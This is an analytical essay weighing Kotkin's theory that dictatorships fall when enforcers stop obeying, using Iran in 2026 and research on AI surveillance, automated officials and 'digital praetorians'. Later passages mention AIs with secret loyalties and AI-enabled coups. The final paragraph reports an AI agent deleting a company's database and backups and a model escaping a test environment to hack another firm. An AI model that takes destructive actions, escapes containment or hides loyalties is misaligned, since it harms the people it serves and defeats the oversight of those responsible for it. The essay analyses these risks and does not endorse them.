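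A regime can also use people who don't believe in it. For *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran*, Saberi (2026) exchanged handwritten messages with a riot police officer from Iran's Kurdish minority. On 7 January the officer wrote that everyone in his station thought the regime was collapsing. His family wanted him to quit. He said he was "in the police force for the income" and strongly opposed using deadly force. He expected his commanders to kill him if he disobeyed an order to shoot.

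By Kotkin's account, a station full of such men should be close to defecting, but in April the officer was still serving. One anonymous man can't represent the whole force, and as a Sunni Kurd under mostly Shiite commanders he had more reason than most to be disaffected. But his fear is the same one that kept Stalin's colleagues in line. Each officer may be ready to stop but not dare to go first, so losing belief doesn't start a bank run unless people can also see others leaving.

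They got another chance when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. US President Donald Trump said the war would pave the way for Iranians to rise up. Saberi's officer said that frightened men had abandoned their bases for hospitals and malls, and that commanders kept moving house. "We are all broken," he wrote. Yet according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026), the Islamic Republic came out of the war intact and its exiled opponents quarrelled more than before. This outcome fits Kotkin's remark about suppressing alternatives better than his remark about the precipice.

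In his essay, Kotkin wrote that authoritarian regimes are least certain to survive during a succession. Iran's regime passed power from father to son in wartime. Israeli officials told Perry (2026, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*) that the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had been badly wounded and had not appeared in public by August. Former intelligence officials thought the Revolutionary Guards might now be making the key decisions, so power seems to have moved towards the armed forces. The Washington Examiner's *Iran’s leadership emerges from war battered and transformed* suggests that the war's damage may have changed the regime for the worse.

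Iran's repression continued on 21 November 2026, when the authorities moved two political prisoners, Milad Armoon and Navid Najjaran, to solitary confinement. Courts had overturned their death sentences for murder, but their families fear the state will execute them on security charges instead (Amiri, 2026, *Iran couldn't execute them for murder, but found grounds on another charge*).

Kotkin could fairly reply that surviving doesn't make a regime legitimate, a distinction Mina (2026) draws about Iran in *Survival Is Not Strength*. The massacres probably reduced what support the regime had left, and the police could still refuse orders next time. But Kotkin told Patel that Iran was on the precipice because its regime was illegitimate, and seventeen months later, illegitimacy looks like a poor guide to when a regime will fall.

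### Cash, jobs and housing

Kotkin's essay, *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, explains the survival of authoritarian regimes better than the interview does. He still warns of sudden runs on "political banks" but says these regimes last far longer than people generally expect. He lists five things to look at in such a regime: its forces of repression, its revenue, the stories it tells about the nation, its control over people's life chances and the international order around it.

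Kotkin argues that a regime can survive without economic growth but not without cash to pay its security forces. Oil and gas are the best source, because a ruler who sells them depends less on taxpayers. Revenue from them has covered as much as a quarter of the cost of Russia's war in Ukraine. North Korea used to forge hundred-dollar bills and now steals from foreign central banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. China relies more on taxes and on exports of manufactured goods. Kotkin wants democracies to target these revenues, for example by penalizing refineries that buy Russian oil.

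Kotkin uses "life chances" to mean jobs, homes and schooling. Where the state is the main employer, people who criticize it risk losing their livelihood. Officials can refuse a family a residence permit or keep a child out of school. People then volunteer to serve a regime they detest. Kotkin thinks this everyday control can give a regime more power than its police do, and he says such control doesn't require far-reaching "tech authoritarianism".

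If Kotkin is right, a government that already controls most jobs and housing has less to gain from new surveillance technology than one might suppose, and a poor country can be thoroughly repressive without it. The essay also weakens his argument about belief, because the riot policeman who stayed for the income is easier to explain if regimes can use pay and fear to make people serve than if they need people to believe.

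### Cold war instead of hot war

Kotkin ended the interview by reversing the economist John Maynard Keynes's saying that in the long run we are all dead. He told Patel that the danger is in the short run, because the United States and China could fight a world war. The Second World War killed at least 55 million people, and he expects a third to kill several times as many. He thinks that if the two countries avoid such a war, democracies will win in the long run because their system is better. He therefore welcomes a cold war, in which they can compete and quarrel without fighting.

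In the essay, Kotkin bases a policy on this. He opposes US efforts to overthrow dictators, because the United States can topple the weaker ones but can't ensure that something better follows, and trying it with Russia or China would risk nuclear war. He would rather make their rulers feel less secure by publicizing corruption and the resentments of their own officials, so that they have less attention to spare for coercing other countries. He assumes that a frightened ruler will be more cautious abroad. Some might be, but a ruler who fears his own officials could also decide that he needs a foreign crisis.

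Kotkin writes that Americans have lost much of their trust in public institutions and no longer share a story about their country. He thinks the United States may be as far from setting a good example as it was in the 1970s, but he expects it to recover, as it has before. Even if he is wrong about that, the case for avoiding a world war is strong. His confidence that time favours the democracies is less secure, because it assumes that dictators will always have to rely on people who might one day refuse orders.

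## Whether AI could replace those people

Kotkin told Patel that repression fails when the people who carry it out stop, but he didn't say what would happen if machines took over their work. The effect would depend on which work the machines did. If they only watched the population, a policeman would still have to make the arrests and could refuse, though refusing would be more dangerous if they watched him too. He would lose the chance to refuse only if a machine did his job. AI already does much of the work of watching populations and some of the work of watching police, but no ruler has yet used robots to put down an uprising.

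### Patel on obedient machines

Patel returned to the subject in March 2026, eight months after the interview, in his essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. It doesn't mention Kotkin, but it makes a strong case that AI could remove the human check on rulers.

Patel was writing about a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the department use the models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, using a power Congress created to keep parts made by the Chinese firm Huawei out of American military equipment. Patel thought the department could reasonably have declined to buy from Anthropic, but he objected to its trying to destroy a company that wouldn't sell on its terms.

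Patel predicts that within 20 years AIs will make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, the government and private business, including soldiers and police. He doesn't explain the figure or the date. AI could take over office work well before policing, since it can already read files, while somebody would still have to build the robot army. His argument would still hold at a much lower percentage, because a ruler who needs a tenth as many policemen has far fewer people to keep loyal.

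Patel gives two examples of people whose disobedience averted disaster. In one, he says, East German border guards refused to shoot people trying to leave in 1989, and the regime collapsed. This simplifies what happened. A party spokesman had mistakenly announced that East Germans could cross at once, and the officers at the Berlin Wall couldn't get clear orders about the crowds that arrived. They still had to use their own judgement, and opened the gates. A machine with a standing order to keep the gates closed might have followed it.

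Patel's other example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at an early-warning station in 1983 when its sensors indicated five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. Patel thinks hundreds of millions of people might otherwise have died. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it has little to do with Kotkin's theory, because Petrov doubted a computer rather than the Soviet system.

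Patel worries that if engineers solve the alignment problem, so that AIs work as intended, a government could have "extremely obedient employees" who never question an order. He therefore asks what an AI should follow when its user, the company that made it, the law and its own sense of right and wrong conflict. Although he admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", he wants AIs to have robust morals of their own.

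An AI with good morals might also fail to notice that it was doing wrong. An OpenAI researcher gives an example in a personal blog post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. If AI agents replaced the staff of the US tax agency and its leaders ordered audits of their political enemies, each agent would see only one taxpayer's file and a legitimate-looking instruction. A human auditor may later read the news and work out what the people being audited have in common, but an agent stops existing when its task ends. The leaders wouldn't need robots for this, because the government already has police to enforce its tax demands.

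Patel would let companies write different constitutions, the documents that set out how their models should behave, and let users choose among them. He also wants laws and norms against governments using AI for mass surveillance and censorship. He doesn't think it will be enough for companies to refuse such uses, because other developers will offer equally good models within a year or so. These ideas might help protect a democracy, but they would do little for people in a country where the ruler writes the laws and decides which models anyone may use.

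### The cost of watching everyone

Patel argues that the United States has escaped mass surveillance partly because no agency has the staff to watch every camera or read every message. He estimates the cost of having a model look at images from the country's 100 million security cameras to show how cheaply AI could do this work.

He assumes one frame every ten seconds, which is about 3.15 million frames per camera each year. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which AI models process data and in which companies charge for them. At $0.10 per million tokens, a camera costs about $315 a year:

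100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. He then assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would bring the cost to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. By 2030, he says, watching the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House.

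This calculation covers only the cost of feeding pictures into the model. It leaves out the cost of the notes the model writes about them, which companies charge for separately, and the cost of collecting and storing video from cameras with many different owners. It also leaves out the work of following one person from camera to camera, and the wages of whoever checks the results and acts on them. The system would also miss much of what happens between frames, since it would see only one every ten seconds.

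The tenfold fall in price is also an assumption. If prices only halved each year, the bill would take more than three years to drop from $30 billion to $3 billion, but that would only be a delay. A rich government that badly wanted such a system could afford it at the starting price, even if the missing items doubled the bill. Patel is probably right that the high cost of surveillance won't protect people from it for long.

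### Does surveillance keep dictators in power?

Cheap surveillance helps a ruler only if it prevents opposition, and the broad figures don't show whether it does. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries scoring above the average rose from 86 to 91. They think AI was a big factor, since it lets security forces sift far more data and is becoming cheap enough for poorer states. But the scores also cover internet shutdowns and disinformation, so the rise doesn't show how much AI contributed.

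Dictatorships have also been lasting longer. Political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, cited by Democracy Digest, found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years since then. Much of that increase came before AI surveillance was common, so AI can't be the main reason for it.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, gives more direct evidence. It compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of unrest since the early 2010s. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative, including in products for ordinary customers. This is some evidence against the idea that repression and good technology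 are incompatible. The study doesn't contradict Kotkin on obedience, because the cameras helped police who were still willing to act.

Another study from the same period found that repression can make data less useful for AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes its abstract, which describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who fear punishment hide what they think, so an AI system that learns from their words has less information about their views. The study used an experiment and data on Chinese censorship, and found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. The loss of accuracy was larger in a crisis, when people revealed what they really thought and the censors most needed help. More data didn't easily fix the problem. AI has improved a great deal since, and today's models may handle coded language better,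 but they still can't detect opinions that people keep to themselves.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that surveillance has a limit that better engineering cannot remove. Any system for finding dangerous people needs a threshold for who counts as dangerous. If the threshold is low, the police harass and anger many innocent people, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian rely on cases and arithmetic and have no new dataset.

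They imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it would also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flagged would be a threat.

The paper's conclusion that no amount of computing power can change this goes too far. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms, which police could check in a week. Such accuracy may be impossible when people are trying to hide, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out. False alarms also don't stop every ruler, as Stalin's terror showed.

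China's experience during the pandemic shows the political harm more clearly. Green, yellow or red health codes on people's phones determined whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to protest over their frozen savings, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them away. In November, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of its controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash".

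But the Henan codes were a deliberate abuse, not a prediction that went wrong, and anger at the lockdowns themselves was a major cause of the protests. The party also stayed in power and punished some of the protesters. The episode shows that digital controls can provoke unrest and force a government to retreat, but not that they weaken its hold on power in the long run.

Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI works well in easier jobs, such as finding a known person in a crowd or sorting leads for human investigators. It can also frighten people into obeying when nobody is watching, since they can't tell how much the system detects. But this fear keeps rulers from knowing how much discontent there is. It also keeps citizens from knowing how many others share their views, which probably makes a political bank run less likely to start but more surprising if it does.

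Feldstein and Joshi point to Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters still forced leaders from office, using smartphones and social media. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex that she expects AI to resemble social media, which sometimes helped people organize and sometimes helped governments repress them.

Surveillance can also work perfectly and still leave a regime without enough men willing to enforce its orders. In Iran, cameras couldn't stop women from breaking the dress code or keep crowds off the streets in January 2026, and the regime resorted to gunmen. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey.

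### Watching the officials

A ruler could use the same technology on the henchmen. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier consider this in *The AI Autocrat* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1 October 2026). In a summary of the article, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky writes that dictators tend to promote loyal mediocrities because they fear their own generals and ministers, and end up with a badly run state. If AI could reveal who was disloyal, they could safely appoint capable people.

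AI can detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky says it probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. They began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored.

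Zero Trust is good evidence for Kotkin's view that rulers depend on the people below them, since officials managed to get rid of a system that worked. But the system detected corruption, which a ruler can often live with. He might even prefer corrupt officials, because he can threaten them with prosecution. He would have much more reason to overrule officials' objections to a system that detected plotters.

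Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, sees this danger in democracies as well. Civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they do or think. AI can now combine records that used to be kept in separate systems, so a leader can find and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa wants stronger legal protection for civil servants.

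False alarms are less of a problem here, because disloyal officials may not be as rare as revolutionaries. Suppose 50 of 1,000 officers are ready to desert. A system that is 99 per cent accurate would flag nearly all of them and only about ten loyal officers. A real system may be far less accurate at judging loyalty, especially among people who know they are being watched. But a state has far more information about its employees than about most citizens, and it can dismiss employees without a trial.

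Using AI to predict disobedience may be the most serious challenge to Kotkin's theory in the near future. If AI can pick out the first few people who are about to disobey, the ruler can move or arrest them before a political bank run starts. AI might prevent many small mutinies this way, but it couldn't do much once whole regiments had refused orders, since the ruler would need other regiments to punish them.

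### Machines that do the job themselves

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the television editor Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto the set of a live news programme with an anti-war sign. An AI presenter would never stage such a protest. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state broadcaster RT, said that some of its presenters were AI-generated. According to Gunitsky, she was pleased that they needed no salary and wouldn't get arrested.

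Governments have announced much larger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These statements suggest that AI will replace office staff well before it replaces soldiers, though neither shows that AI can do the work.

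Replacing people in routine work would alone matter, because dictatorships need many people to do it. An OpenAI researcher notes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that 1 per cent of East Germans served as informants, on top of the full-time secret police. AI agents doing the same work wouldn't leak secrets or disobey an illegal order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) likewise warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves.

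Gunitsky and Schneier reply that the ruler would still need engineers to build, maintain and retrain the AI. He couldn't judge such technical work, so the engineers could decide which threats he heard about, or delay a warning by a few hours while a rival marched on the capital. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who abandoned the emperor Nero and whose successors auctioned off the empire.

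Russia already gives such people special treatment. When computer specialists began leaving in 2022, the government deferred their military service, subsidized their mortgages and excused their companies from taxes. It also exempted the specialists when Putin called up reservists that September. Gunitsky explains that a regime may need only a few engineers but can't know in advance which ones, so it has to keep them all.

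Most dictatorships can't build the best AI themselves and will have to rent it. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police depended on a foreign model could lose access to it within hours. China is less vulnerable because it has strong AI companies of its own.

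Gunitsky and Schneier make a good case that AI won't make a dictator safe. They are less convincing on whether ordinary people would keep any power over him. A few dozen well-paid engineers would have less in common with a crowd than the peasant soldiers in Petrograd did, and a ruler could more easily buy them off or watch them. If they did betray him, they might well do it for another strongman, as the Roman guards did, and he would then control the same machines.

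On the other hand, an engineer can quietly sabotage a system without first finding out whether his colleagues agree, an option Stalin's officials did not have. Forethought also warns that an AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a ruler might never be sure that his AI was loyal to him.

Rulers may need engineers only temporarily. Gunitsky thinks AI systems won't run themselves in the foreseeable future, but he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced they soon would. Writing and repairing software is among the things AI does best, so a ruler could stop depending on programmers sooner than on soldiers.

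A ruler couldn't yet count on AI systems to obey him. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes how one AI agent deleted a company's database and its backups that April, and how an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another company. Such failures might make a ruler hesitate to arm AI systems, but they wouldn't protect a crowd as the soldiers' refusal did in Petrograd, because these systems hadn't refused the tasks people gave them and did the damage while pursuing them.
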